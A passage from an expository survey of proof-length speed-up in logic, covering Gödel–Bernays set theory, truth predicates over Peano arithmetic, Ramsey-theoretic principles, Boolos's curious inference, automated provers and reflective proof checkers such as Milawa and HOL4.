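for every x, if J(x), then Con_ZF(x).

Suppose J(x), and take a proof in ZF of at most x symbols. All its formulas have depth at most x, so S records whether they are true. GB can show by induction that each line is true, because the induction mentions S but does not quantify over classes. ZF has infinitely many replacement axioms, each stating that if a formula assigns one set to every member of a given set, then the assigned sets together form a set. These axioms are true because S lets GB treat the formula as a class, and GB's single replacement axiom covers all classes. The proof therefore cannot end in a contradiction.

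If GB proved J(x) for all x, it would prove Con(ZF). ZF would then prove it too, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Pudlak writes that Solovay discovered, in unpublished work, an initial segment on which GB proves ZF consistent, and that Petr Vopěnka considered a similar construction.

### Reaching the tower function

GB could derive J(n) from J(0) in n steps, but this would give no great saving. Solovay's method of shortening an initial segment reaches much larger numbers. Let J⁺(x) be the formula

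for every z, if J(z), then J(z + x).

J⁺ is closed under addition. If it holds of x and y, then J(z) implies J(z + x), which implies J(z + x + y). Let J₁(x) be J⁺(2^x). J₁ holds of 0, because J is closed under adding 1. If J₁ holds of x, it also holds of x + 1, because 2^(x+1) is 2^x + 2^x. So J₁ is also an initial segment, and setting z to 0 shows that J₁(x) implies J(2^x).

The same construction turns J₁ into a segment J₂ for which J₂(x) implies J₁(2^x), and so on. Six rounds are enough to reach 2^65,536, the value of the tower function at 5. Each of these statements implies the next:

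J₆(0),  J₅(1),  J₄(2),  J₃(4),  J₂(16),  J₁(65,536),  J(2^65,536).

GB has now proved Con_ZF(2^65,536). In ZF, a proof of this sentence needs about 2^65,504 symbols, by the lower bound for finite consistency statements.

J occurs twice in the definition of J₁, but the device that keeps partial truth definitions short also works here. Let t be the tower function. Pudlak reports that GB has a proof of Con_ZF(t(n)) with on the order of n² symbols, whereas any ZF proof has at least t(n)^ε symbols for some ε > 0. So if the GB proof has m symbols, the shortest ZF proof can be as long as an exponential tower of twos with height on the order of √m. Ignoring constants, a GB proof of 10,000 symbols corresponds to a tower of 100 twos.

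Fischer (2014) explains in *Truth and Speed-Up* why each level of the tower requires a new segment. The method can make a segment closed under addition and then under multiplication, because both operations are associative. Exponentiation is not associative, and Jeff Paris and Costas Dimitracopoulos proved that one cannot in general define a shorter segment closed under it.

### The matching upper bound

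Solovay proved in 1990 that GB never shortens proofs by much more than this. If GB has an m-symbol proof of a sentence about sets, then ZF has a proof whose length is at most an exponential tower of twos, with height at most a constant times √m.

Such a bound comes from cut elimination. The cut rule, a general form of modus ponens, lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. (It is unrelated to the initial segments that are also called cuts.) Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without the cut rule. In a cut-free proof from GB's axioms, every class comes from the axioms for forming classes, so each class is defined by a formula about sets. Replacing each class with its definition gives a proof in ZF.

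Removing the lemmas can increase a proof's length to a stack of twos whose height is proportional to the depth of the formulas. But one can first rewrite a proof of m symbols so that its formulas have depth of order √m, which gives a stack of the height in Solovay's theorem. Pudlak observes that these results also show √m is the best possible bound on depth, because with a smaller bound, cut elimination would produce proofs in ZF shorter than the lower bound.

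### Sets of numbers and induction

ACA₀ is related to PA much as GB is to ZF. It adds variables for sets of numbers, and every formula without quantifiers over sets defines a set. In full second-order arithmetic, every formula defines a set, so the numbers that satisfy the arithmetical version of J form a set. Induction then shows that J holds of every number, and Con(PA) follows. This argument fails in ACA₀, which proves no new theorems of arithmetic. But ACA₀ does prove the consistency of PA on an initial segment, so it has non-elementary speed-up over PA.

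Fischer states that any theory that contains PA and proves PA's consistency on an initial segment has non-elementary speed-up over PA. Such a theory can still be conservative over PA if the definition of the segment uses vocabulary that PA lacks.

Another example is IΣ1, the fragment of PA with induction for Σ1 formulas, compared with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which has a symbol for every primitive recursive function but allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. The two theories prove the same sentences of the form "for every x there is a y", if the rest of the sentence can be checked by a simple computation. Aleksandar Ignjatović proved in 1990 that IΣ1 has tower-sized speed-up over PRA. *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama, 2020) lists this as a standard case of such speed-up, together with ACA₀ over PA.

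Here, fast-growing functions can replace the truth records. F_{x+1}(n) is computed by applying F_x n + 1 times, starting from n. IΣ1 proves, by induction on the number of applications, that if F_x has a value for every input, then so does F_{x+1}. But the statement "F_x has a value for every input" is too complex for IΣ1 to use in an induction on x. The numbers x for which it holds therefore form an initial segment that IΣ1 cannot prove to contain every number. Roughly, a PRA proof of x symbols mentions only functions that F_x outgrows. If x lies in the segment, IΣ1 can evaluate the terms in the proof and show that every line is true.

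### Truth predicates over Peano arithmetic

One can add a truth predicate to PA instead of sets. The theory CT⁻ adds a predicate T for "is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic" and axioms stating that T satisfies Tarski's conditions for all sentences. It has no induction axioms for formulas that contain T, and it is conservative over PA.

CT⁻ has at most polynomial speed-up over PA, even though T applies to sentences of every depth, while the truth records in ACA₀ reach only as far as an initial segment. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2019) proves this bound by giving a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA proof of the same sentence.

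What CT⁻ lacks is a proof that all the axioms of PA are true. For each particular axiom A, it proves that A is true. It cannot combine these infinitely many results into one statement. Fischer points out that the usual proof of Con(PA) from a truth predicate applies induction to T twice:

- to show that all the axioms of PA are true, and
- to show that every line of a proof is true if the axioms are.

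Fischer shows that adding the axiom "all axioms of PA are true" to CT⁻ gives it non-elementary speed-up while keeping it conservative over PA. The usual soundness argument for PA uses induction to show that the axioms are true and again to show that each line of a proof is true. Here the new axiom replaces the first induction, and an initial segment of the numbers replaces the second. The segment contains each x for which all PA proofs of at most x lines have true conclusions. With induction for all formulas containing T, the theory could prove that the segment contains every number, but it would then also prove Con(PA) and no longer be conservative.

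Fischer's paper left open whether CT⁻ itself has a large speed-up, so the later polynomial bound does not conflict with it. Fischer had already noted that CT⁻ does not prove the consistency of PA on an initial segment, because PA can interpret CT⁻. The paper also sketches an argument by Albert Visser that such an interpretation rules out non-elementary speed-up for Π1 sentences. Enayat and colleagues found that the general claim behind this argument needs a further condition, such as that the stronger theory has only finitely many axioms. Their counterexample adds to PA, for every n, the axiom

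Con_PA(t(n)).

PA already proves each of these sentences, so the new theory has the same theorems, and PA interprets it trivially. But each sentence now has a one-line proof of about log n symbols, while any proof of it in PA has at least t(n)^ε symbols.

The speed-up from a truth predicate also depends on the theory it is added to. If that theory has finitely many axioms, as IΣ1 does in a suitable formulation, CT⁻ can prove that each axiom is true, and so prove that they all are. Enayat and colleagues note that Tarski's conditions are then enough for non-elementary speed-up.

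A simpler truth theory has only the axioms "A is true if and only if A", one for each arithmetical sentence A. Fischer shows that it has at most polynomial speed-up over PA. A proof of m symbols contains no formula of depth greater than m, so PA's truth definition for formulas up to that depth can replace the truth predicate T throughout. PA proves the resulting axioms with proofs of polynomial length.

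These results bear on deflationism, the philosophical view that "true" is only a device for expressing things, such as the generalisation "every theorem is true". Fischer argues that large speed-up is a sign that a truth predicate adds expressive power, and so counts in favour of a deflationist theory that has it. By this standard, the axioms of CT⁻ do well over IΣ1 but poorly over PA. The standard therefore seems to measure how the truth axioms interact with the underlying theory, not just the expressive power of the truth predicate.

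### What keeps a saving small

Enayat and colleagues convert a CT⁻ proof of n symbols into a PA proof using a general result about axioms of limited length. For each n, PA proves that any arithmetical sentence of depth at most n that follows from CT⁻ axioms of at most n symbols also follows from PA axioms of at most p(n) symbols, where p is a polynomial. The length of PA's proof of this is polynomial in n.

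1. PA verifies that the given proof is a proof of A from CT⁻ axioms of at most n symbols.
2. By the general result, PA concludes that A follows from PA axioms of at most p(n) symbols.
3. Using a partial truth definition, PA proves that those axioms are true, and therefore that A is true.
4. PA passes from "A is true" to A.

Each step has polynomial length.

This method cannot work for ACA₀. PA can prove the consistency of its own axioms up to any fixed length, so the general result for ACA₀ would let PA prove the consistency of each finite part of ACA₀. But ACA₀ is finitely axiomatisable, so PA would then prove Con(ACA₀) and hence Con(PA).

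CT⁻ avoids this problem because any finite part of it contains only finitely many induction axioms. Once we add "all axioms of PA are true", a finite part implies all of PA, and the saving becomes large. GB also has a finite list of axioms that implies all of ZF. In these examples, a large saving arises when finitely many axioms of the extension imply infinitely many axioms of the original theory. The theory with the axioms Con_PA(t(n)) gives a large saving in a different way. No finite part of it implies the rest of PA, but its axioms include sentences that PA can prove only at great length.

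### Weak König's lemma and Ramsey's theorem

Kołodziejczyk and colleagues observe that the best-known conservative extensions in arithmetic typically give either tower-sized or at most polynomial speed-up. Several polynomial cases involve RCA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers in which computable sets exist and induction holds for Σ1 formulas. Weak König's lemma is the principle that every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite branch. Adding it to RCA₀ gives no new theorems of arithmetic, and Jeremy Avigad proved that it shortens proofs of the existing ones at most polynomially. He describes a richer model inside RCA₀ without fully specifying it, and uses short proofs to transfer results back.

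Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if one gives each pair of numbers one of two colours, some infinite set has all its pairs in the same colour. Ludovic Patey and Yokoyama showed that adding this theorem to RCA₀ yields no new theorems of the form "there is a number such that, for all numbers, …", preceded by universal quantifiers over numbers or sets. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues later proved that the speed-up for proofs of such sentences is at most polynomial. If the proofs had become enormously shorter, the conservation result might have mattered little in practice.

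Over the weaker theory RCA₀*, however, Ramsey's theorem has non-elementary speed-up, even for Σ1 sentences. RCA₀* replaces Σ1 induction with induction for bounded formulas and the axiom that 2^x has a value for every x.

The explanation again uses an initial segment, I, which consists of the numbers that belong to every initial segment with a Σ1 definition, where the definition may refer to sets. RCA₀* proves that I is closed under multiplication and that t(x) has a value for every x in I. With Ramsey's theorem added, it also proves that I is closed under exponentiation, so the numbers x for which t(x) is in I form another initial segment. Solovay's method gives a proof, of length polynomial in n, that t(n) is in this second segment. Therefore t(t(n)) is in I, and t(t(t(n))) has a value. Without Ramsey's theorem, the same method proves only that t(t(n)) has a value.

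In *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) use I to compare Ramsey's theorem with three of its consequences. A colouring is stable if, for each number, all but finitely many of the pairs that contain it have the same colour. The cohesive Ramsey theorem states that every colouring is stable on some infinite set. The stable Ramsey theorem states that every stable colouring has an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. The chain–antichain principle states that every partial order on the numbers has an infinite subset in which either every two elements are comparable or no two are.

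| Added to RCA₀* | Functions under which I becomes closed | Speed-up over RCA₀* |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey's theorem for pairs | exponentiation | non-elementary |
| Cohesive Ramsey theorem | exponentiation | non-elementary |
| Stable Ramsey theorem | x^(log x) and similar functions | at most polynomial |
| Chain–antichain principle | none beyond multiplication in general | at most polynomial |

The polynomial bounds hold for the same class of sentences as the result on RCA₀.

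The differences come from finite combinatorics. A set must have size roughly exponential in k to guarantee k numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. For partial orders, size polynomial in k is enough to guarantee k elements that are pairwise comparable or pairwise incomparable.

It is not clear whether every such case fits one of the two patterns. *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* (2024) asks whether Ramsey's theorem has exponential speed-up over RCA₀ with an extra collection principle. This principle states that if every number below some bound has a witness of a certain kind, then there is a single number below which they all have such witnesses. A speed-up that is exponential but not much more than that would fall between the two patterns.

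### Two lists of axioms for a decidable theory

Decidable theories do show intermediate speed-ups. The double-exponential speed-up for Presburger arithmetic mentioned earlier is between two lists of axioms with the same theorems. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026) prove it and a similar result for the algebra of the real numbers in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*. Neither proof uses consistency statements.

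Both lists of axioms for Presburger arithmetic contain the same basic facts about addition. One adds induction for every formula, and the other adds, for each prime p, the axiom that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1 when divided by p. This axiom has a separate case for each of the p remainders, so it has more than p symbols.

The sentences with very different proof lengths state that

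every number x can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive y up to 2^(2^n).

Presburger arithmetic has no symbol for multiplication, but a formula of length polynomial in n can define x × y for all y up to this limit. The definition expresses y as a × b + c with a, b and c at most 2^(2^(n−1)), which reduces the multiplication to smaller ones. The same device for avoiding repeated subformulas keeps the formula short.

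The proof is easy with induction. Suppose x leaves remainder r when divided by y. Then x + 1 leaves remainder r + 1, unless r + 1 equals y, in which case the remainder is 0 and the quotient goes up by one. The proof has the same form for every n, so its length is polynomial in n.

The other list requires an axiom for a large prime. For each prime p, Pakhomov and Daoud construct a model in which the axioms for all smaller primes hold but the axiom for p fails. Besides the natural numbers, the model contains expressions aX + b, where b is an integer and a is a positive fraction whose denominator has only prime factors smaller than p. One can divide X by any smaller prime in this model. But dividing X by p with a remainder would require the fraction 1/p, which is not available. There is always a prime between 2^(2^n − 1) and 2^(2^n), so every proof from these axioms has more than

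2^(2^n − 1)

symbols. For n = 10, this is about 10^308.

For the real numbers, the first list contains the axioms of an ordered field and the least upper bound principle for every definable set. The second list replaces that principle with axioms stating that positive numbers have square roots and that polynomials of each odd degree have roots. The test sentences imply that 2 has a yth root for each whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n). The first list gives this root directly, as the least upper bound of the numbers whose yth power is at most 2. A proof from the second list must use an axiom for polynomials of some odd degree that is at least 2^(2^n − 1). To show this, Pakhomov and Daoud start with the rational numbers and repeatedly add real square roots and real roots of polynomials of odd degree below a prime p. The resulting field does not contain a pth root of 2.

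In both cases, a scheme with short instances replaces gigantic axioms. For Presburger arithmetic the saving is at most triple-exponential, since every true sentence has a proof within that bound from the remainder axioms. For the real numbers, Pakhomov and Daoud conjecture that some fixed number of nested exponentials also bounds proof length, which would rule out tower-sized savings like those of GB and ACA₀.

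## Savings on ordinary theorems and in working proof checkers

Most of the sentences with enormous savings so far are about proofs, and logicians built them to show such savings. A few, such as the Paris–Harrington instances and the divisibility sentences, are only about numbers. How far such savings extend into ordinary mathematics is disputed. The evidence comes from a handful of worked examples and from programs that check formal proofs.

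### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 George Boolos published a first-order inference with five premises, each meant for all x and y:

1. f(x, e) = s(e)
2. f(e, s(y)) = s(s(f(e, y)))
3. f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))
4. d(e)
5. if d(x), then d(s(x))

The conclusion is

d(f(s(s(s(s(e)))), s(s(s(s(e)))))).

The symbols have no fixed meaning, but it helps to read e as 1 and s as "the next number". The conclusion is then d(f(5, 5)), and the first three premises define f, so that f(1, y) = 2y, f(2, y) = 2^y, and f(3, y) is a power tower of y twos. Both f(4, 4) and f(5, 3) equal a power tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

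The inference is valid because premises 4 and 5 give d(1), d(2), d(3) and so on up to d(f(5, 5)). Boolos showed that a first-order proof without the cut rule needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps, a result recounted in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022). Such a proof can use premise 5 only through particular instances, "if d(k), then d(k + 1)". If the instance for some k below f(5, 5) were missing, we could let d mean "is at most k", and every instance in the proof would be true while the conclusion was false. So the proof must contain the instance for every k below f(5, 5).

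Second-order logic adds variables for sets and the comprehension axioms, under which every formula defines a set. A set is inductive if it contains e and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. The short proof uses the set N of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.

1. The set of all y with f(e, y) in N is inductive. It contains e because f(e, e) is s(e). If f(e, y) is in N, so is f(e, s(y)), which is s(s(f(e, y))).
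2. If the set of all y with f(x, y) in N is inductive, then so is the corresponding set for s(x). It contains e because f(s(x), e) is s(e). Now suppose f(s(x), y) is in N. It then belongs to every inductive set, including the set of all z with f(x, z) in N. So f(x, f(s(x), y)) is in N, and by premise 3 this is f(s(x), s(y)).
3. Four uses of step 2 lead from 1 to 5. The set of all y with f(5, y) in N is therefore inductive, so it contains 5, and f(5, 5) is in N.
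4. By premises 4 and 5, the objects that satisfy d form an inductive set. Everything in N belongs to it, including f(5, 5).

Replacing 5 with 6 adds one more use of step 2, so the second-order proof of d(f(n, n)) grows slowly with n, while the cut-free first-order proof grows faster than every primitive recursive function.

The comprehension axioms add no first-order conclusions, so this is another conservative extension. Any structure that satisfies the premises still satisfies them when one adds all its subsets. The saving far exceeds the towers of Gödel–Bernays set theory because the definition of N quantifies over all sets, including N itself. Gödel–Bernays and ACA₀ do not allow such definitions.

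Lemmas would not make the first-order proof short enough to write down. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, argue that the lemma one needs quantifies over properties, which first-order logic cannot express. This rules out a direct copy of Boolos's proof, but not every other short proof. Cut elimination rules out the others, because it lengthens a proof of m symbols to at most a stack of twos with height roughly proportional to m. Since f(5, 5) is itself a stack of f(4, f(5, 4) − 1) twos, m must be about as large as that height.

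The gap comes from the axioms about sets rather than from whether the logic is first-order or second-order. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is first-order, yet it proves in about a page that every structure satisfying Boolos's premises also satisfies his conclusion.

### How much help the machines needed

Benzmüller and Chad Brown checked Boolos's complete proof by computer in 2007, using the systems Omega and Mizar, and Jeffrey Ketland checked it again in Isabelle/HOL in 2022. Finding the proof automatically is harder. Benzmüller and colleagues report that several automated provers for higher-order logic could not find it without guidance.

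They then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of p(x, y) as "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set". With these, three provers found a proof within the 300-second limit. The table also includes variants that state the definitions as comprehension axioms or merge them into one.

| What the humans supplied | Prover | Processor time (seconds) | Inferences in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
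| Two definitions | E | 13.8 | 45 |
| Two definitions | Zipperposition | 85.7 | 29 |
| Two definitions | Leo-III | 231.0 | 445 |
| Two comprehension axioms | Leo-III | 215.8 | 409 |
| One merged definition | E | 0.3 | 47 |
| One merged comprehension axiom | E | 0.2 | 53 |

The inference counts of different provers are not comparable, because a single inference can accomplish more in one prover than in another. But all the counts are tiny compared with f(5, 5).

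E found the lemmas without help, including the one that takes the inductive set for x to the inductive set for s(x). The researchers were surprised and concluded that full automation was within reach. For any problem that defines a function by recursion, they proposed defining the inductive sets and stating that the function's values stay inside the smallest one, but they had not yet tested this recipe. The definition of p contains much of the idea of the proof, so the human contribution was substantial even though it took few symbols. In the October 2026 account, a person still supplies the definition.

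The provers fail to generate it because their search methods, which descend from those of first-order provers, are designed to avoid cuts. This keeps the number of possible next steps manageable, since a prover that may introduce any lemma or definition has infinitely many options. But it also removes some short proofs from the search space. A stronger logic can therefore make a short proof exist without making it easier to find.

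### Trees

Boolos designed his inference to make a point about logic, while Harvey Friedman looked for similar effects connected with theorems that mathematicians had proved for their own sake. One of these is Kruskal's tree theorem of 1960: in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. An embedding matches the points of one tree with points of the other so that the point where two branches part goes to the point where their images part.

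Friedman's finite form of Kruskal's theorem limits the size of the trees. For every k there is an n such that, whenever T₁, …, T_n are trees and each T_i has at most k + i points, some T_i embeds in a later T_j. For a particular k this is a Σ1 sentence, because a given n can be verified by checking finitely many sequences of trees. Even Robinson arithmetic therefore proves every instance, though the check may be enormous.

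Kruskal's theorem, which concerns infinite sequences, gives a much shorter proof. If no n worked for some k, there would be sequences of every length in which no tree embeds in a later one. Since there are only finitely many trees of each size, one could build an infinite sequence of this kind, contradicting Kruskal's theorem. Full second-order arithmetic proves Kruskal's theorem, so it can prove such an instance with a proof of ordinary length.

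There is a concrete lower bound for a weaker theory, Π¹₂-BI₀. Every proof in this theory of a certain Σ1 sentence has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, cites this bound from a 1985 paper by Rick Smith, which belongs to the line of research that Friedman began. Π¹₂-BI₀ is still much stronger than PA. It has variables for numbers and sets of numbers, and it allows certain inductions along infinite well-orderings.

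### Colourings and one more level of induction

Freund also uses the Paris–Harrington principle, but compares theories that are much closer together, neighbouring fragments of PA. Let PH(k, m, n, N) state that the numbers 0, …, N − 1 are enough for the principle when there are k colours, the coloured subsets have n elements and the one-coloured set H must have at least m elements. For any particular k, m and n, the claim that a suitable N exists is a true Σ1 sentence, so every fragment of PA proves it.

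With induction for formulas with n − 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, the theory IΣ_{n−1} can follow a natural combinatorial argument. A primitive recursive function computes the proof from n and the number of colours, and the proof covers every m at once. With one level less, the situation changes completely. Freund shows that for some elementary function e and all sufficiently large n, no proof in IΣ_{n−2} of

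"some N satisfies PH(e(n), n + 1, n, N)"

has a code below F_ε0(n − 3). At this rate of growth, it hardly matters whether one measures a proof by its code or by its number of symbols. If one takes away another level of induction, eight colours are enough for a similar bound, F_ε0(n − 4). It is open whether a fixed number of colours would also do for IΣ_{n−2}.

The argument first takes a fixed fragment IΣ_k and extracts numbers from its proofs. PA proves uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences provable in IΣ_k, which says that if p is a proof that some N has a certain property, then some N does have it. PA can therefore prove that a function g is total, where g computes such an N from p and the parameter n. If the smallest suitable N is huge, p must be huge as well, because otherwise g(p, n) would be too small. Paris and Harrington had shown that the smallest N for n colours, n-element subsets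 and m = n + 1 eventually outgrows every provably total function of PA, so the shortest proofs in IΣ_k outgrow all these functions too.

In the main result the fragment changes with n, so no single IΣ_k suffices. Freund instead adapts the idea behind the slow consistency statement and considers "slow" proofs in PA, which count as drastically larger when they use complex induction axioms. The reflection axiom for slow proofs yields functions that grow much more slowly than F_ε0, slowly enough for the same extraction argument to work.

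Freund concludes that IΣ_{n−2} has no natural sequence of proofs for these instances, as well as no short proofs. If the proofs for n = 1, 2, 3, … all follow one intelligible idea, it should be possible to show by fairly elementary means that the idea leads to a correct proof each time. But elementary means cannot prove that a very fast-growing function has a value for every input, so the lengths of such proofs cannot grow too fast. The premise about intelligible ideas is philosophical, and Freund knows of no formal condition that guarantees that a sequence of proofs is natural.

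Smith's lower bound is a specific number for a single sentence, and in principle one could verify it by inspecting every shorter proof. But the number depends on details of the formalisation that are hard to establish in full. Freund's lower bound holds for any reasonable way of coding proofs, but only for "sufficiently large" n, and Freund concedes that such n may be too large for the theorem to have any practical significance.

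### Computing instead of inferring

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Many have a small kernel that accepts only the basic rules of the logic, a design that goes back to the Edinburgh LCF system. Some researchers have long feared that proofs spelled out in such small steps would be too slow for serious use. They proposed reflection as a remedy, a term that covers two different techniques.

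In computational reflection, the user writes a procedure, proves it correct, and then runs it. For example, a step-by-step proof that two sums of the same thousand terms in different orders are equal uses the commutative and associative laws thousands of times. Alternatively, one can prove once that two lists of terms have equal sums if sorting them gives the same result, and then let the computer sort the lists. This requires no new axiom. Logical reflection instead lets one accept a sentence because one has proved that it is provable.

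Computational reflection can save only a limited amount, because if the procedure takes s steps, its run can be turned into an ordinary proof whose length is polynomial in s. The text of the proof may be much shorter because it omits the run, but the computer still has to do the computation when it checks the proof. Parikh's theorem on short proofs of provability gives much larger savings, because it doesn't require running the long check.

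In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995), Harrison surveyed the arguments for reflection and was sceptical. According to *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), he found no evidence that reflection had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, though he conceded that the speed-up was sometimes significant. One reason is that users of LCF-style systems have a method that takes less work. They can often state a complicated pattern of inference as a single theorem, prove it once, and then instantiate it with little further work.

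That verdict is three decades old, and the best-known success came later. The ssreflect library for the proof assistant Coq, which supports computational reflection, played a key part in formally verifying the four-colour theorem. Polynomial savings can matter a great deal when they cut the time needed to check a proof from a year to an hour.

In 1990 Stuart Allen and colleagues proposed an early example of logical reflection for the proof assistant Nuprl, a rule that infers φ from "φ is provable". Each use of the rule has a level ℓ and requires a proof that φ is provable using the rule only at levels below ℓ. Fallenstein and Kumar explain the levels as a safeguard against inconsistency. Arthan used Nuprl's rule as his example when he asked the question that Solovay answered with Φ, though a Nuprl user would not want to prove Φ itself.

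### Milawa's layers

Milawa, a theorem prover in Lisp, uses logical reflection systematically. Jared Davis's *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009) starts with a simple checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive steps, such as instantiation and cut, and then adds ten stronger checkers. Level 2 adds rules for propositional logic, Level 10 adds rewriting with conditional equations, and Level 11 accepts whole proof tactics as single steps.

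Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how Milawa moves from one level to the next. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of code and a command called "switch", which replaces the current proof checker with a new one. Before the kernel will obey, the user must prove a sentence called the fidelity claim. It says roughly that

if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts some p as a proof of φ.

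From then on, Milawa accepts φ as soon as the new checker accepts x, and nobody has to produce p. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that Davis proved that the detailed proof exists, and that the trusted checker confirmed this existence proof.

So the switch command works like the reflection rule, and in principle it could deliver savings like Parikh's. A user could define a checker that behaves like the original but also accepts Solovay's Φ without a proof, provided the usual axioms are present. Proving the fidelity claim for this checker takes little more than the short proof that Φ is provable. After the switch, Φ would take one step. Davis built his levels for a more modest purpose, to spare the user the primitive steps behind routine reasoning.

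Published proof sizes, measured in conses (the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data), show how many such steps Milawa's proofs contain. In a demonstration, Davis and Myreen define a function that tests whether an object occurs in a list. The proofs that this definition is acceptable, chiefly that the function always halts, came to 3,409,472 conses. The proof of a lemma stating that a list is always bigger than any of its elements came to 4,712,680. According to Myreen (2019), the bootstrap proof, which establishes the fidelity of all the levels, is a 4-gigabyte file with more than 500 million distinct conses and takes 16 hours to run.

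Measuring the saving would require proofs of the same theorem at two different levels, which these figures do not provide. The 16 hours are spent only once, and are worthwhile only if they shorten the later proofs by more than that in total.

Milawa's levels add no theorems as long as the fidelity claims are true. A fidelity claim asserts that certain proofs exist, and a consistent logic that is not Σ1-sound could prove such a claim even when it is false. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by proving in another system, HOL4, that Milawa's logic is sound. Milawa's own logic could not prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They also verified the kernel and the Lisp system that runs it, down to the machine code.

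### A reflection axiom for higher-order logic

HOL4 is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, or HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added to it theorems of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". These are local reflection axioms for HOL, so HOL alone cannot prove all of them, and they depend on an assumption about very large sets.

The construction uses two copies of HOL. The user works in the outer copy. The inner copy is a formal description of HOL within HOL, made up of coded formulas and proofs.

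1. An existing theorem, proved in outer HOL, says that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL.
2. The assumption provides a large enough collection of objects to build one particular model, in which each inner expression stands for a copy of the corresponding outer object.
3. A program goes through φ piece by piece and produces a theorem stating that the inner version of φ is true in this model exactly when φ holds.

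The method assumes that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's basic type of individuals. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by uniting fewer than that many smaller sets. The sentence φ must not mention the collection on which the model is built, because the model would then have to contain a copy of itself. The method works for any other φ, and a variant gives uniform reflection for formulas with a number variable.

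Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to verify programs that replace themselves with new versions, but their approach would also allow a proof checker to be extended in a way that Milawa does not. Milawa requires that the original checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring only that everything the new checker accepts be true. Such a checker could accept sentences that HOL does not prove, such as Con(HOL), and by the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski there would then be no computable limit on how much it could shorten proofs. This approach requires believing that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

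### Rare, or merely unnoticed

Huge savings arguably hardly ever occur in practice. The known examples come from logicians who were looking for them. Harrison found no technique that depended on reflection, and several principles that mathematicians do use, such as weak König's lemma over RCA₀, shorten proofs at most polynomially. Milawa's large proofs consist of routine steps that a better checker compresses, and nothing about them suggests a speed-up the size of an exponential tower of twos.

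The opposing view is that mathematicians already benefit from these shorter proofs. They work informally in something like Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, and nobody tries to prove a theorem about colourings in IΣ_{n−2}. Anyone who sees Boolos's premises recognises a definition by recursion and uses induction, which amounts to using the set N, so the long proof never comes up. The same is true of proof assistants. HOL already has sets of numbers, sets of sets and so on, so it proves Con(PA) and allows the shorter proofs that follow from it. Harrison was judging what reflection adds to logics that are already strong.

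The two views are compatible because they concern different steps. Moving from weak arithmetic to set theory brings enormous savings on some statements that are not about proofs, as the trees and colourings show. It is much less clear whether moving beyond set theory would do the same for theorems that mathematicians care about. Martin Davis (1998), in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, hoped that large cardinals would help in finding "short neat proofs where only clumsy unwieldy ones were previously available", but gave no example. He was replying to a message that quoted a 1983 note by Joel Spencer, which suggested that some short interesting theorems might have no short proofs.

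The lack of examples is weak evidence, because we know only the theorems whose proofs were short enough to find. If a theorem's shortest proof in set theory had 10³⁰ symbols, the theorem would look like an open problem. If someone then proved it in ten pages from a large cardinal axiom, the axiom would seem necessary. By Carl's result, no program can tell in general whether an extra axiom was needed, so the saving could go unrecognised even after the short proof was published.

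## When a strengthened system is inconsistent

A new axiom can contradict the old ones, and the stronger system then proves every sentence, true or false. For consistency axioms there is an exact condition:

T + Con(T) is inconsistent if and only if T ⊢ ¬Con(T).

Adding a sentence to a theory produces a contradiction exactly when the theory refutes that sentence, so T + Con(T) is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬Con(T). Because T is consistent, ¬Con(T) is a false Σ1 sentence, which says that a search for a contradiction in T succeeds.

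The theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. T + Con(T) therefore proves both Con(T) and ¬Con(T) within a few lines.

A theory can also stay consistent through many additions of consistency statements and become inconsistent at the next one. Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA proves that PA proves 0 = 1". T + Con(T) is consistent, but adding the consistency of T + Con(T) produces a contradiction. If the axiom has n copies of "PA proves that" in front of 0 = 1, the theory stays consistent through the first n − 1 additions and becomes inconsistent at the nth. After k additions, the theory is equivalent to PA plus the original axiom and the negation of the same sentence with only k copies.

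### Which additions are safe

Σ1-soundness rules out such failures. If T is Σ1-sound, it does not prove the false Σ1 sentence ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. It is also Σ1-sound. Suppose it proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then T proves

¬Con(T) ∨ σ.

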